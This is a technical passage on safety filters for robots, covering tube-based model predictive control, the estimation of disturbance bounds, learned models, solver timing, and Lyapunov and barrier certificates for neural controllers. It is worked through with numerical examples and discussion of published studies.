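Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, use this recursion for robots with nonlinear equations. They measure the deviation as a weighted combination of the errors in position, speed and so on, chosen so that the correction always reduces it. A constraint $g_j(x,u) \leq 0$ then becomes

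$$g_j(z_k, v_k) + q_j\, r_k \leq 0,$$

where the constant $q_j$ converts the size of the tube into the units of that constraint. The optimiser has to track only one extra state variable, $r_k$. A less cautious alternative, which tracks a full ellipsoid around the plan, would add 78 for a drone with 12 state variables.

The problem remains recursively feasible because each new tube fits inside the old one. If the robot lands 1 cm away from the predicted state, a new plan can start there with a tube of zero width and reuse the old commands with corrections. After $k$ steps, the new plan is at most $\rho^k w$ away from the old one and its tube has size $r_k$. The old tube at that moment has size $r_{k+1} = r_k + \rho^k w$. At the third step of the old plan, for example, the new plan is at most 0.64 cm off and its tube adds 1.8 cm, for a total of 2.44 cm, which is the size of the old tube at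 that step. The terminal set must also tolerate errors, but by the end of a 15-step plan the shift has shrunk to about 0.35 mm.

### What the margin costs

Take a robot 60 cm wide in a corridor 1 m wide, which leaves 20 cm on each side. With $\rho = 0.8$, the room in which it can plan shrinks quickly as $w$ grows:

| Error per step, $w$ | Limit of the margin | Room left on each side |
|---|---|---|
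| 0 | 0 | 20 cm |
| 1 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm |
| 2 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 4 cm | 20 cm | 0 |

With an error of 4 cm per step, the filter can barely plan a long drive through the corridor, even though the robot would probably get through without touching the walls. Better corrections help as much as a better model. With weaker corrections ($\rho = 0.9$ instead of 0.8), an error of 2 cm per step would use up all the room.

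The corrections also need some of the motors' strength, so the plan can't use all of it. If the cart reserves 0.3 m/s² of its 2 m/s² of braking for corrections, a planned stop from 2 m/s takes 1.18 m instead of 1 m. With the 5 cm margin, the cart must start braking 1.23 m from the wall.

Using the same worst-case $w$ everywhere is too cautious where the model is more accurate, as it is for a car's tyres at low speed. Köhler and colleagues let $w$ depend on the state and command, and the optimiser computes the tube along each candidate plan. Plans through conditions that are hard to predict get wider tubes, which reach the constraints sooner, so the robot avoids those conditions without a separate rule. Their bound can't directly describe a mismatch that depends on earlier events, such as one caused by a load still swinging from the last turn. They call a general treatment of such cases an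 open problem.

### Where the error bound comes from

$w$ has to be specified before the mathematics can be applied, and according to *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (Benders, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), designers often guess it. For example, they assume that wind stays below a fixed strength, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but unrealistic outdoors. An earlier quadrotor study that did test on hardware added extra safety margins of more than half a metre by rule of thumb.

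Benders and colleagues estimate the bound from recorded motion instead. The recordings contain neither the disturbances nor the exact state, so their method searches for the smallest disturbances and measurement errors that together explain the data. It repeats the search with updated weights until the estimates converge, then draws a box around all the estimated disturbances. The centre of the box corrects the model, and its size becomes the bound. In a quadrotor simulation with a deliberately wrong model, they went from data to a working controller within two hours. The controller kept to its constraints, but future disturbances could exceed a bound estimated from past ones.

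*Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) reports a flight test of such a bound on a small Crazyflie quadrotor that repeatedly rolled, pitched and turned. The experiment used a tube around a fixed reference motion, with no MPC or neural network. For each axis, the bound was the largest disturbance in ten calibration flights of the same manoeuvre. In eight further flights, no disturbance exceeded the bound, and all 14,099 measured frames lay inside the tube.

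The number of frames makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because frames from the same flight are closely related. If the largest disturbance on an axis was equally likely to occur in any of the 18 flights, there was a 56% chance that it would fall among the ten calibration flights. So on any one axis, the other eight flights were more likely than not to stay within the bound, even though each new flight had a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding it. The tube has more slack than the disturbance bound, with a largest yaw error of 6.6° against a limit of 20.8°.

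This slack exists because the worst case occurs only if every error pushes the same way. If the errors in the 1 cm example were independent and spread evenly between −1 and +1 cm, the typical deviation would be about 1 cm, far below the 5 cm limit. Tubes that engineers estimate by random simulation, as in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025), call for caution because independent random draws almost never produce the long run of errors in one direction that a steady wind causes.

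Engineers can also separate the sources of error. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) isolates outside disturbances by recording the system near its resting state with no command applied. The model predicts almost no movement there, so nearly all the recorded movement comes from disturbances. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) starts with a deliberately loose bound and learns a tighter one from data.

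A robot can also estimate the disturbance as it moves and plan with the estimate. In *Fixed-time Disturbance Observer-Based MPC Robust Trajectory Tracking Control of Quadrotor* (2024), this cut the root-mean-square position error of a real quadrotor hovering in a 5 m/s wind by 84%. But a tube needs a limit on the worst remaining error, which a root-mean-square figure doesn't provide.

### When an error exceeds the bound

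Suppose the robot misses its predicted position by 3 cm in one step, although $w$ is 1 cm. The plan allowed for only 1 cm of error in that step, so if it ran close to a constraint, the robot may now be 2 cm past it. If the robot is in the middle of the corridor, the solver finds another plan.

Near the edge, the solver may find no feasible plan, and the deterministic guarantee no longer holds. The robot can still follow its previous plan with corrections. If all later errors stay within the bound and the corrections still work, the extra 2 cm shrinks by the factor $\rho$ each step, to about 2 mm after ten steps. One gust is often harmless in practice. A wrong value for the robot's mass is more serious because it adds to the error at every step. If the true bound is 1.5 cm, the tube should have been 7.5 cm wide.

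Many implementations let the solver break constraints for a large penalty, as the miniature racing car's filter did. Wabersich and colleagues explain that if the penalty is large enough, the solver breaks a constraint only when it has no alternative. With this approach, the robot always has a command to carry out, but it may never return to the safe set.

A CBF filter can degrade more gradually. If model error lowers the rate of change of the barrier $h$ by at most $e$, the filter enforces only $\dot h \geq -c\,h - e$ on the real robot, so $h$ cannot fall below $-e/c$. With $e = 0.1$ m/s, the robot loses at most 1 cm of its margin when $c = 10$ and at most 10 cm when $c = 1$.

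This result requires the system to have enough force to recover once $h$ is negative. The cart with $h = d - v^2/4$ has no braking force left for this, because that barrier already assumes full braking. With $h = d - v^2/3$, the cart would keep some braking in reserve.

### Correcting the model with data

The most direct way to shrink the tube is to improve the model. Engineers usually keep the physics they know and learn the rest:

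$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + f_{\text{learned}}(x_k,u_k) + e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the error that remains. Suppose that 0.8 cm of the 1 cm error per step is systematic, such as friction that the model leaves out, and 0.2 cm is random. If the learned correction captures the systematic part to within 0.1 cm, $w$ falls from 1 cm to 0.3 cm and the margin from 5 cm to 1.5 cm. The robot gains 3.5 cm on each side of the corridor. In exchange, the safety argument now depends on that 0.1 cm, and so on a learned component.

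Ways of justifying such a number differ mainly in what they assume:

| Basis of the error bound | What must be true | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A margin tuned in tests | The tests included the worst conditions | None |
| A limit on how fast the error can change between data points | The limit is correct, and so is the bound on measurement noise | Deterministic |
| A Gaussian process | The error is as smooth as the designer assumed, and the noise follows a bell curve | Statistical |
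| Agreement among several networks | Where they agree, they are right on average and do not underestimate the noise | Deterministic if the noise is bounded |
| Proven limits on a network's output | The robot stays within an assumed distance of the network's predictions | Deterministic for the length of the plan |

A learned correction can be useful even without a proven bound. Wabersich and colleagues describe a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing machine, that tilted beyond its limits despite a CBF filter because the model differed from the physical machine. With a learned correction, the Segway stayed within its limits.

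### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the model error in a new situation from errors measured in similar ones, and it reports how uncertain the prediction is. The designer defines "similar" through a kernel, most often

$$k(z,z') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are two combinations of state and command, $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the error before any data arrive, and $\ell$ sets how far apart two situations can be and still tell us about each other.

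Suppose the typical error is 1 cm, $\ell$ is 1 m/s, and an engineer measures the error precisely at a speed of 1 m/s. The uncertainty drops to 0.47 cm at 1.5 m/s but is still 0.99 cm at 3 m/s. If $\ell$ were 0.25 m/s, the uncertainty at 1.5 m/s would also be 0.99 cm. The error bound therefore depends heavily on $\ell$, which software often selects from the same data.

The filter needs an error bound that holds at all states simultaneously. A band of 1.96 standard deviations covers the true error with 95% probability at any one state, but a robot visits thousands of states. Wabersich and colleagues note that a band that covers the whole error function usually requires further knowledge about the error, and can be too wide to be practical. If such a band holds everywhere with probability $p$, a filter that is safe for every error within it keeps the robot safe at all future times with probability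 at least $p$.

They also restrict backup plans to regions where the data make the model reliable. In their simulated example, a quadrotor learned to approach a landing point close to the ground. Its filter used a related statistical model, fitted to the quadrotor's responses to 100 random commands at a safe height. The filter gradually tightened the constraints over the plan's 20 steps, by about a fifth at the end, and aimed for a 90% probability of safety. The quadrotor completed all 240 learning episodes without hitting the ground, but did hit it when learning without the filter.

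Gaussian processes get slower as data accumulate. With ten times as many data points, computing the uncertainty of one prediction takes a hundred times as long, and the solver needs many predictions for every plan. Approximations exist, but this slowdown is a major reason to use neural networks, whose prediction time doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

### Ensembles of neural networks

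An ordinary network gives a prediction with no estimate of its reliability. A common remedy is an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same task. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the random noise. Where their predictions differ, there was probably too little training data.

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictive filter that uses five such networks. The filter is meant to protect robots during reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. It computes one tube per network, and every tube must respect the constraints and end in the terminal set. The networks started with 8,000 measurements, collected in less than three minutes of operation under a simple, safe controller.

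In four simulated tasks, the filter allowed far fewer constraint violations than methods that only discourage them, but it did not eliminate them. The solver failed to find a plan in up to 2% of steps, and in about 39% of steps in the worst run with a two-joint arm. Adding a rough physics model, with parameters 20% off, cut violations about tenfold. The guarantee assumes that the ensemble captures the robot's real path, an assumption Gronauer and colleagues call very strong.

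The optimiser makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because it searches for any plan that looks safe, including plans that look safe only because the model is wrong. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, address this problem with a constraint on certainty. For a single state variable, their measure is

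$$G = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{variance of the networks' disagreement}}.$$

With 1 cm of noise, $G$ is 0.8 if the networks differ by 0.5 cm and 0.2 if they differ by 2 cm. The filter requires $G$ to stay above a threshold throughout the tube, so it rejects plans that lead into unfamiliar states. As the robot gathers data, the permitted region grows.

Within that region, the tube for one state variable again grows as $r_{k+1} = \rho\, r_k + w$, apart from an allowance for the model's curvature. The networks' average slope and the correction together determine $\rho$, and the networks' noise estimate determines $w$. Disagreement between the networks does not widen the tube. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, neither the tube nor the certainty constraint accounts for the error. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the networks are unbiased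 wherever they are sufficiently certain. This assumption most needs testing on a real robot, because networks trained on the same data can easily share a mistake.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Given the correct noise limit and smoothness constants, the tube contained all 100,000 runs. They then tested the whole filter during reinforcement learning on a pendulum, the cart and pole, and a drone with 12 state variables. It allowed fewer constraint violations than Gronauer and colleagues' filter, especially on the two harder tasks, and the policies learned about as well as without a filter. However, these tests used a simpler tube without corrections, and they state that the simplifications break the formal guarantee.

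### Proven limits on a network's output

Chen, Chee and colleagues, in *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization* (2023), take the network as given and prove what it can output. They use these limits in a predictive safety filter. Around each point of a reference path, a verification tool computes two linear functions that enclose the network's output:

$$\underline{G}\,z + \underline{g} \;\leq\; f_{\text{net}}(z) \;\leq\; \overline{G}\,z + \overline{g}.$$

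The filter uses the average of the two functions as its model and treats the gap between them as an additional disturbance. This turns planning with a neural network into a quadratic program whose size does not depend on the network's size. The functions are valid only within a small region around the reference path. A larger region gives the planner more freedom but widens the gap, which in turn widens the tube.

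The test system was a simulated pendulum with limits on its movement. A standard controller broke the limits at 12% to 27% of time points, depending on the test, but never broke them with the filter. The filter did not always find a plan it could certify, even while the pendulum remained safe. A certificate covers only the steps in the current plan, because the method has no terminal set.

The verification tool bounds the error between the network and its linear approximation. Chen and colleagues assume a bound on the remaining error, between the network and the robot, as in any other tube. Their experiment did not test this assumption because it used a neural network with added noise in place of the pendulum. On a physical robot, engineers would have to estimate the bound from data and would face the same difficulties as in estimating $w$.

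All three studies of network-based filters used only simulation. Frauenknecht and colleagues say a main limitation is that their optimisation converges slowly, and they want to bring it closer to real time before moving to hardware. Gronauer and colleagues limited their networks to 20 neurons per hidden layer, also because of slow optimisation.

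## Solving the optimisation problem in time

The guarantees so far assume that a feasible plan is ready whenever the robot needs a command. But solvers take time, and the robot keeps moving while the solver runs. At 1.9 m/s, the cart covers 9.5 cm during a 50 ms solve. Engineers can allow for a known delay by predicting where the robot will be when the plan is due and planning from there. That doesn't help if the solver misses its deadline or returns no plan.

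### What a solver does and how it fails

With a nonlinear model there is usually no formula for the best plan, so a solver starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Most solvers for MPC use one of two methods.

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) approximates the problem near the current guess by a QP, using linear functions for the model and constraints and a quadratic function for the objective. It solves the QP, moves to the solution and repeats. In the earlier example, the cart was 1 m from the wall at 1.9 m/s, and the filter needed the command closest to +2 m/s² that still allowed a stop. Starting from +2, SQP gives −0.75 after one round, −0.946 after two and the correct −0.947 after three. The first answer is unsafe because a cart that brakes at only 0.75 m/s² for that step will hit the wall at about 0.3 m/s, even if it brakes fully from then on.

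An interior-point method adds a penalty to the objective that grows without limit near the edge of the constraints, then shrinks the penalty in stages. For the cart, it would minimise

$$(a-2)^2 - \mu \log(-0.947 - a)$$

for smaller and smaller values of $\mu$. With $\mu = 1$ the answer is −1.11 m/s², with 0.1 it is −0.96 and with 0.01 it is −0.95. All three brake hard enough, so it would be safe to stop early here. Many practical interior-point solvers don't have this advantage, because they start outside the constraints to avoid having to search for a safe starting point first.

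Both methods search only near the current guess. Suppose a box blocks the robot's path, with a gap on either side. A solver that starts with a path on the left improves that path and may never find a shorter one on the right. If the left gap is too narrow, the solver may fail even though the right gap is open. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the robot has no safe plan. Convex problems, such as the QPs in CBF filters, don't have this difficulty.

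### Why a mediocre plan is good enough

The shifted-plan proof requires only that the current plan meet the constraints, so the plan need not be optimal. A filter with a suboptimal plan is still safe, but it changes the policy's command more than necessary, which reduces performance.

Ordinary MPC must also bring the robot to its target, which takes slightly more than a feasible plan. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that the robot still converges when the solver stops early, as long as the plan the robot applies is feasible and improves on the previous plan shifted by one step.

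An unfinished solve may not meet even the first condition, as happened with the cart's −0.75. In that paper's method, the intermediate plans match the nonlinear model only approximately, but the error has a proven bound, so designers can allow for it by tightening the constraints. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) instead preserves recursive feasibility by assuming that the state constraints form an invariant set. For the cart, the designer would have to supply $v^2/4 \leq d$, and a predictive filter is meant to make such formulas unnecessary.

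### Keeping the previous plan in reserve

Reusing the plan from the previous step, shifted by one time step, takes less computation than any other protection against a slow or failed solve. The shifted plan gives the solver a good first guess (a warm start) and gives the robot a safe fallback if no better plan arrives. *Suboptimal MPC with a Computation Governor* (2024) studies a controller that always stops after a set number of iterations and resumes from the same point at the next step.

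With a stored 15-step plan, the cart's solver could fail for 1.5 s, by which time the cart would have stopped. This works only if a separate timer switches to the stored plan at the deadline. If the software waits for the solver instead, the motors keep carrying out an old command.

The wheel loader also falls back on a stored plan. The safety proof by Roullier and colleagues assumes a new command every 0.25 s, but on the real machine the average interval was 0.28 s, which they attribute to scheduler overhead, and one gap lasted 0.59 s. The loader was moving slowly towards its final position during that gap. At 2 m/s, it would have travelled 0.68 m further than in a 0.25 s step.

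### Slack variables and the way back to safety

A stored plan can also become useless, for instance after a gust stronger than the tube allows for. If the robot is then outside the filter's safe set, no feasible plan exists and a faster solver won't find one. Slack variables keep the problem solvable. For each planned step $i$, the filter replaces the constraint $c(x_i) \leq 0$ with

$$c(x_i) \leq \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \geq 0,$$

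where the slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the plan may break the limit. The filter first finds the smallest total slack that makes a plan possible, then chooses the plan within that allowance whose first command is closest to the proposal.

Slack alone may not bring the robot back to safety. Suppose the best plan breaks a limit by 3 cm at its fifth step. One step later, the shifted plan breaks it by 3 cm at its fourth step. The total slack is the same, so nothing forces it to shrink. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, solve this by making the limits stricter the further ahead they apply:

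$$c(x_i) \leq -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \qquad 0 = \Delta_0 < \Delta_1 < \Delta_2 < \dots$$

If each limit is 0.5 cm stricter than the one before, a plan that needs 3 cm of slack at its fifth step needs only 2.5 cm when that step becomes the fourth. Total slack therefore falls from one control step to the next. If a plan can't reach the terminal set in time, a barrier function measures how far outside the set it ends, and the objective penalises that distance heavily.

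With these two changes, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the robot converges back to states with a fully safe plan, provided it starts within a certain region and the model is exact from then on. They demonstrate the recovery in two simulations, one of a vehicle. The filter must solve two optimisation problems per step, but the first depends only on the robot's state, so the filter can solve it while the policy computes its proposal.

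Recovery is useful when a violation can be reversed, as when a car that has drifted over a lane marking returns to its lane. The cart that is 1 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s would still crash, even though it would receive a command at every step, because slack variables relax the limits on the state but not those on the brakes.

### Solvers with a proven run time

Almost every solver lets engineers cap the number of iterations. A cap limits the run time but not the error in the answer, and *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) calls it a "cheating" way to certify a solver. The paper defines a certified solver as one that, before the deadline, either returns an answer of a stated accuracy or detects that the problem has no solution. Infeasibility has to be detected by then so that the backup controller can start in time.

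Common methods fall short of this. Active-set methods, which guess which constraints will be at their limits and then correct the guess, are often fast but can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case. The interior-point methods in most software usually finish in fewer than 50 iterations but can diverge on some problems. Wu and colleagues' solver always takes exactly

$$N_{\text{iter}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\epsilon/m)}{\ln(1 - 0.4142/\sqrt{m})} \right\rceil$$

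iterations, rounded up to a whole number, where $m$ is the number of constraints plus one and $\epsilon$ the required accuracy. For 100 constraints and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ that is 438 iterations, and for 400 constraints it is 948. The certificate thus costs about nine times as many iterations as an ordinary solver is likely to need on the smaller problem. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with $O(n^3)$ Time Complexity* (2025) also fixes the number of iterations in advance, and its total work grows with the cube of the problem size. An iteration count translates into seconds only on a computer with predictable timing.

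Both results cover convex QPs, so they apply to CBF filters and to predictive filters with linear models. But SQP solves a nonlinear problem as a series of QPs, and a certificate for each QP does not bound how many will be needed. In *Safe-by-Design*, Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025) reformulate the problem by shrinking the prediction horizon to an instant, so that each step requires only a small convex QP. Their method still recovers the theoretical guarantees of a scheme with a much longer horizon. They tested it on a simulated spacecraft.

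### Solve times on robot hardware

Most published solve times are measurements without a proven limit. Some of the fastest come from Nath and Chou (2026), in *μMPC*. They train a model that describes a quadrotor's 12 state variables through 128 auxiliary ones, chosen so that the equations become linear. The solver can then do its most expensive matrix calculation in advance, and only multiplications and simple corrections remain for the flight itself. These are their median times for a quadrotor that plans 100 steps ahead:

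| Computer | Limits on commands only | With an obstacle as well |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor | 0.13 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano, processor only | 1.3 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 3.1 ms | 42.6 ms |

Even the Raspberry Pi could typically plan around an obstacle 20 times a second. However, meeting every deadline depends on the slowest solve, which the median doesn't show. On the Jetson, the standard deviation with an obstacle was 9 ms, more than the median. In another of Nath and Chou's tests, TinyMPC, a solver for microcontrollers, had a median solve time of 0.036 ms but a mean of 0.85 ms, so a few solves must have taken far longer than the rest.

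When Nath and Chou's solver reaches its iteration limit, it returns its current plan even if the plan breaks a constraint. In their simulation of drones sharing a 25 m cube, none collided when there were 50 drones, but 2.6% were in at least one collision when there were 200. They also ran a controller on a Crazyflie quadrotor with a 168 MHz processor, where planning 75 steps took about 25 ms in flight. That version had no constraints, so the test is evidence about fast control but not about safety.

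Solve times vary widely across other robots. *Full-Dynamics Real-Time Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Heavy-Duty Hydraulic Manipulator* (2025) describes a controller that used warm starts to send a real hydraulic arm a new command every millisecond. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), average solve times were 12 to 35 ms. For a robot arm, they rose from 5.7 to 39 ms as the horizon grew from 5 to 60 steps. A trained network with a safety check took under 0.5 ms, which explains the interest in replacing the solver.

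Designers can reduce solving time by shortening the planning horizon. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, plan only a short way ahead and rely on a large terminal set for safety beyond that. In simulation and on a real Flexiv arm, their controller kept to its constraints better than standard MPC and a reactive safety filter. Their proof of recursive feasibility assumes an exact terminal set, so it doesn't cover the arm experiments, which used a neural network to approximate the set.

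### Shield-Loco: a slow filter beside a fast policy

The timing problem is worse for legged robots because their feet hit and leave the ground many times a minute, and each contact changes the forces abruptly. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) filters a learned walking policy on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using a full physics simulation as the model. The policy runs 50 times a second, but the filter runs only about three times a second.

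This is possible because the filter changes only the desired footholds, not the motor commands. The policy takes these footholds as input and outputs target joint positions. At each planning step, the filter simulates the robot, including the policy, over the next five footsteps. If no part of the robot hits an obstacle in the simulation, the filter leaves the planned footholds unchanged. Otherwise, it searches for better ones while the policy keeps the robot walking.

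Derivatives are of little use in this search, because moving a foothold by a centimetre can turn a clean step into a collision. The filter therefore uses a sampling-based optimiser, which tries out random plans and needs only a score for each. In the version called model predictive path integral control (MPPI), it draws 512 random variations of the current plan, simulates them in parallel on a graphics card and takes a weighted average:

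$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{\lambda (S_k - S_{\max})},$$

where $p_k$ is a candidate plan, $S_k$ its score and $S_{\max}$ the best score. A large $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the best candidates. The cross-entropy method (CEM) averages only a top group and ignores the rest. A third version, replica exchange, runs 20 searches with different values of $\lambda$ and lets them swap plans, so that cautious searches can profit from what adventurous ones find.

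Sampling works with any simulator, but it can't prove that no safe plan exists. Averaging good plans can also produce a bad one. If one plan puts a foot to the left of a cable and another puts it to the right, their average may put it on the cable. Shirwatkar and colleagues therefore move footholds at least 8 cm away from obstacles, both in the samples and in the final plan. With replica exchange, these corrections cut the number of planning steps with a predicted violation from 19.8 to 7.9 per run. Collisions still only incur a large penalty in the score, and the filter needs every obstacle's shape and position in advance.

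In simulated clutter, the filter reduced contact with obstacles to about 30 time steps per run, whichever optimiser it used. A CBF filter and a grid-based filter, both of which treated the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, did worse and also strayed further from the planned footholds. Shirwatkar and colleagues then gave the optimiser more iterations. With replica exchange, the averages over ten runs were:

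| Iterations | Time per plan | Planning steps with a predicted violation | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

The robot walked worse even though its plans improved. The policy makes about 32 decisions during a 639 ms search, so the new footholds suit a position the robot has already left. With both MPPI and CEM, the number of time steps in contact rose from about 30 to about 50. Gao and colleagues describe this risk for robots in general, since both the robot's body and its surroundings change during computation.

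Shirwatkar and colleagues believe the trade-off is fundamental to filters that run alongside a policy in this way. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the computer was too slow. At three plans a second, each plan has 333 ms, which is enough for one or three iterations but not six, so a faster computer should allow more iterations before contact rises. Longer horizons had a similar effect, but several contact counts in that test exactly match counts from runs with other settings, so it adds little independent evidence.

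On the physical Go2, a separate computer ran the filter and sent footholds to the robot over a cable. Planning took about 200 ms for a horizon of six footsteps and 400 ms for eight. All hardware runs succeeded, though Shirwatkar and colleagues don't report how many there were. They note that the robot stays stable even when the optimiser is slow, because the policy keeps running. However, the robot could still collide with something while following outdated footholds, and they claim no safety guarantee.

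Most of the remaining contact in simulation came from the policy, which swung a leg through an obstacle while moving between two safe footholds or took an extra, unplanned step. The filter can predict many of these mistakes by simulating the policy, but it can only choose among the movements that the policy produces. If the policy drags a foot across the cable for every available foothold, choosing a different foothold will not prevent contact.

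A filter that predicts the robot's movement through a policy therefore depends on how that policy behaves. The MPC filter in *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) has the same dependence, because it sends safe velocities to a learned walking controller and relies on it to follow them. Roullier and colleagues at least measured this dependence. They replayed recorded commands through their model, including one to stop completely, and enlarged every obstacle by the largest position error they found. That margin is only as good as the recordings, but engineers can test it. Shield-Loco has no equivalent for the path of a swinging leg.

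## Proving a neural controller safe with Lyapunov and barrier functions

All the filters described so far check commands while the robot moves. Engineers can omit this check if they prove before deployment that the network's own commands are safe.

A proof that a neural controller is safe usually uses a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. Engineers show that from every state in some region, the network's command changes this number in the required direction. If the robot also stays in the region, the same holds at every later state, so checking one step from each state in the region is enough to cover all future steps.

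### What must hold at every state

In state $x$, the network $\pi$ outputs the command $\pi(x)$, and the model $f$ predicts the next state $x^+ = f(x, \pi(x))$. The network is fixed after training, so $x^+$ depends only on $x$.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the robot settles at its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and must fall at every step by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

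$$V(x^+) \leq (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ drops below a tenth of its starting value within 22 steps. The states where $V$ is below some value $\rho$ form a level set. A robot that starts in this set can't leave it while $V$ keeps falling, because leaving would require $V$ to rise. If every state in the set also meets the constraints, the set is an invariant safe set, and $V$ proves safety as well as arrival.

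A barrier function $h$ proves safety alone. If $f$ now stands for the rate at which the state changes, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \geq -c\,h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \geq 0.$$

One-step CBF filters use the same inequality, but they only need some allowed command to satisfy it. Here the network's command has to.

For the cart with the cautious safe set $h = d - v^2/3$, the condition limits the acceleration that the network may output:

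$$\pi(d, v) \leq 1.5\left(\frac{c\,h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $c = 1$, the network must brake at 1.25 m/s² or harder when the cart is 1 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s. Across all states between 0.9 and 1.1 m and between 1.4 and 1.6 m/s, the strictest requirement is 1.46 m/s², for the closest and fastest cart. A crude check accepts this box of states only if the network brakes at least that hard everywhere in it. For a box half as wide in each direction, 1.36 m/s² is enough. Smaller boxes lower the braking requirement, but there are more of them to check.

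The same tools can check whether the robot can satisfy a hand-designed CBF's condition within its command limits. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, point out that when the command enters the equations linearly, the best command always lies at a corner of the allowed set. The verifier therefore only has to try the corners, and there are 128 of them for an arm with seven separately limited motors.

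### Why the level set must stay inside the verified box

Most verification tools take a box as input, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Proving that $V$ falls everywhere in a box does not by itself make the box a region of attraction, because the robot may leave it and the proof does not cover states outside it.

A test system used by Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, shows how far a path can stray. Its two state variables follow

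$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2.$$

They prove that a certificate $V$ decreases throughout the box from −10 to 10 in both variables, and describe the system as stable within that box. But a path that starts inside it, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, leaves after about 0.3 time units, and $x_1$ climbs to about 810 before the path returns. A check confined to the box can't show that the path will return. By itself, it establishes only that paths converge if they start in level sets of $V$ that fit inside the box.

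The simplest remedy is to use the largest such level set, but it can leave out most of the box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give the example of a two-dimensional system that moves 10% closer to the origin at every step, with $V$ equal to the squared distance. If the system starts in a square around the origin, it stays there, so the whole square is a region of attraction. The largest level set inside the square is a circle, which covers 79% of its area. With eight state variables, the corresponding ball would fill 1.6% of its box.

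Yang and colleagues instead let the level set extend past the box and keep the part inside. For every state $x$ in the box $\mathcal{B}$, the verifier must prove that

$$\bigl(V(x^+) \leq (1-\kappa)V(x) \;\text{ and }\; x^+ \in \mathcal{B}\bigr) \quad \text{or} \quad V(x) \geq \rho.$$

From any state in the box with $V$ below $\rho$, the robot then stays in the box and $V$ stays below $\rho$, so the argument repeats at the next step. $V$ need not fall from states elsewhere in the box. When Yang and colleagues required $V$ to fall throughout the box for a simulated quadrotor, they always found states that violated the condition. They obtained a proof with the weaker condition.

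In continuous time there is no next step to check, so the verifier must instead show that the robot's motion doesn't point outward wherever the level set touches a face of the box.

Near the target, $V$ and its rate of change both shrink to zero, and rounding errors make their signs hard to determine. Verifiers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their verifier excludes states within $10^{-6}$ of the target, compared with about $10^{-2}$ for one competing tool. If the excluded neighbourhood is a level set, the proof still shows that the robot enters it and stays there.

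### Bound, split and repeat

The most successful verifier in this area is α,β-CROWN, an open-source tool that Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial. It works as follows:

1. The engineer writes the controller, the model and the certificate as one long computation $F(x)$, such as $(1-\kappa)V(x) - V(f(x,\pi(x)))$, so that the proof amounts to showing that $F$ is positive.
2. The tool looks for a counterexample. It starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that lowers $F$. If it finds a state where the condition fails, it stops.
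3. Otherwise it computes a linear function that lies below $F$ everywhere in the box. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so its minimum is easy to find. If the minimum is positive, the condition holds in the whole box.
4. If the minimum isn't positive, the tool splits the box in two and repeats the third step on each half.

A system with one state variable shows why both the linear functions and the splitting are useful. Let

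$$x^+ = x + 0.5\,u, \qquad u = -\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

where ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This tiny network computes $u = -x$, so $x^+ = 0.5x$, and starting states between −1 and 1 lead to states between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier has to discover this from the formula.

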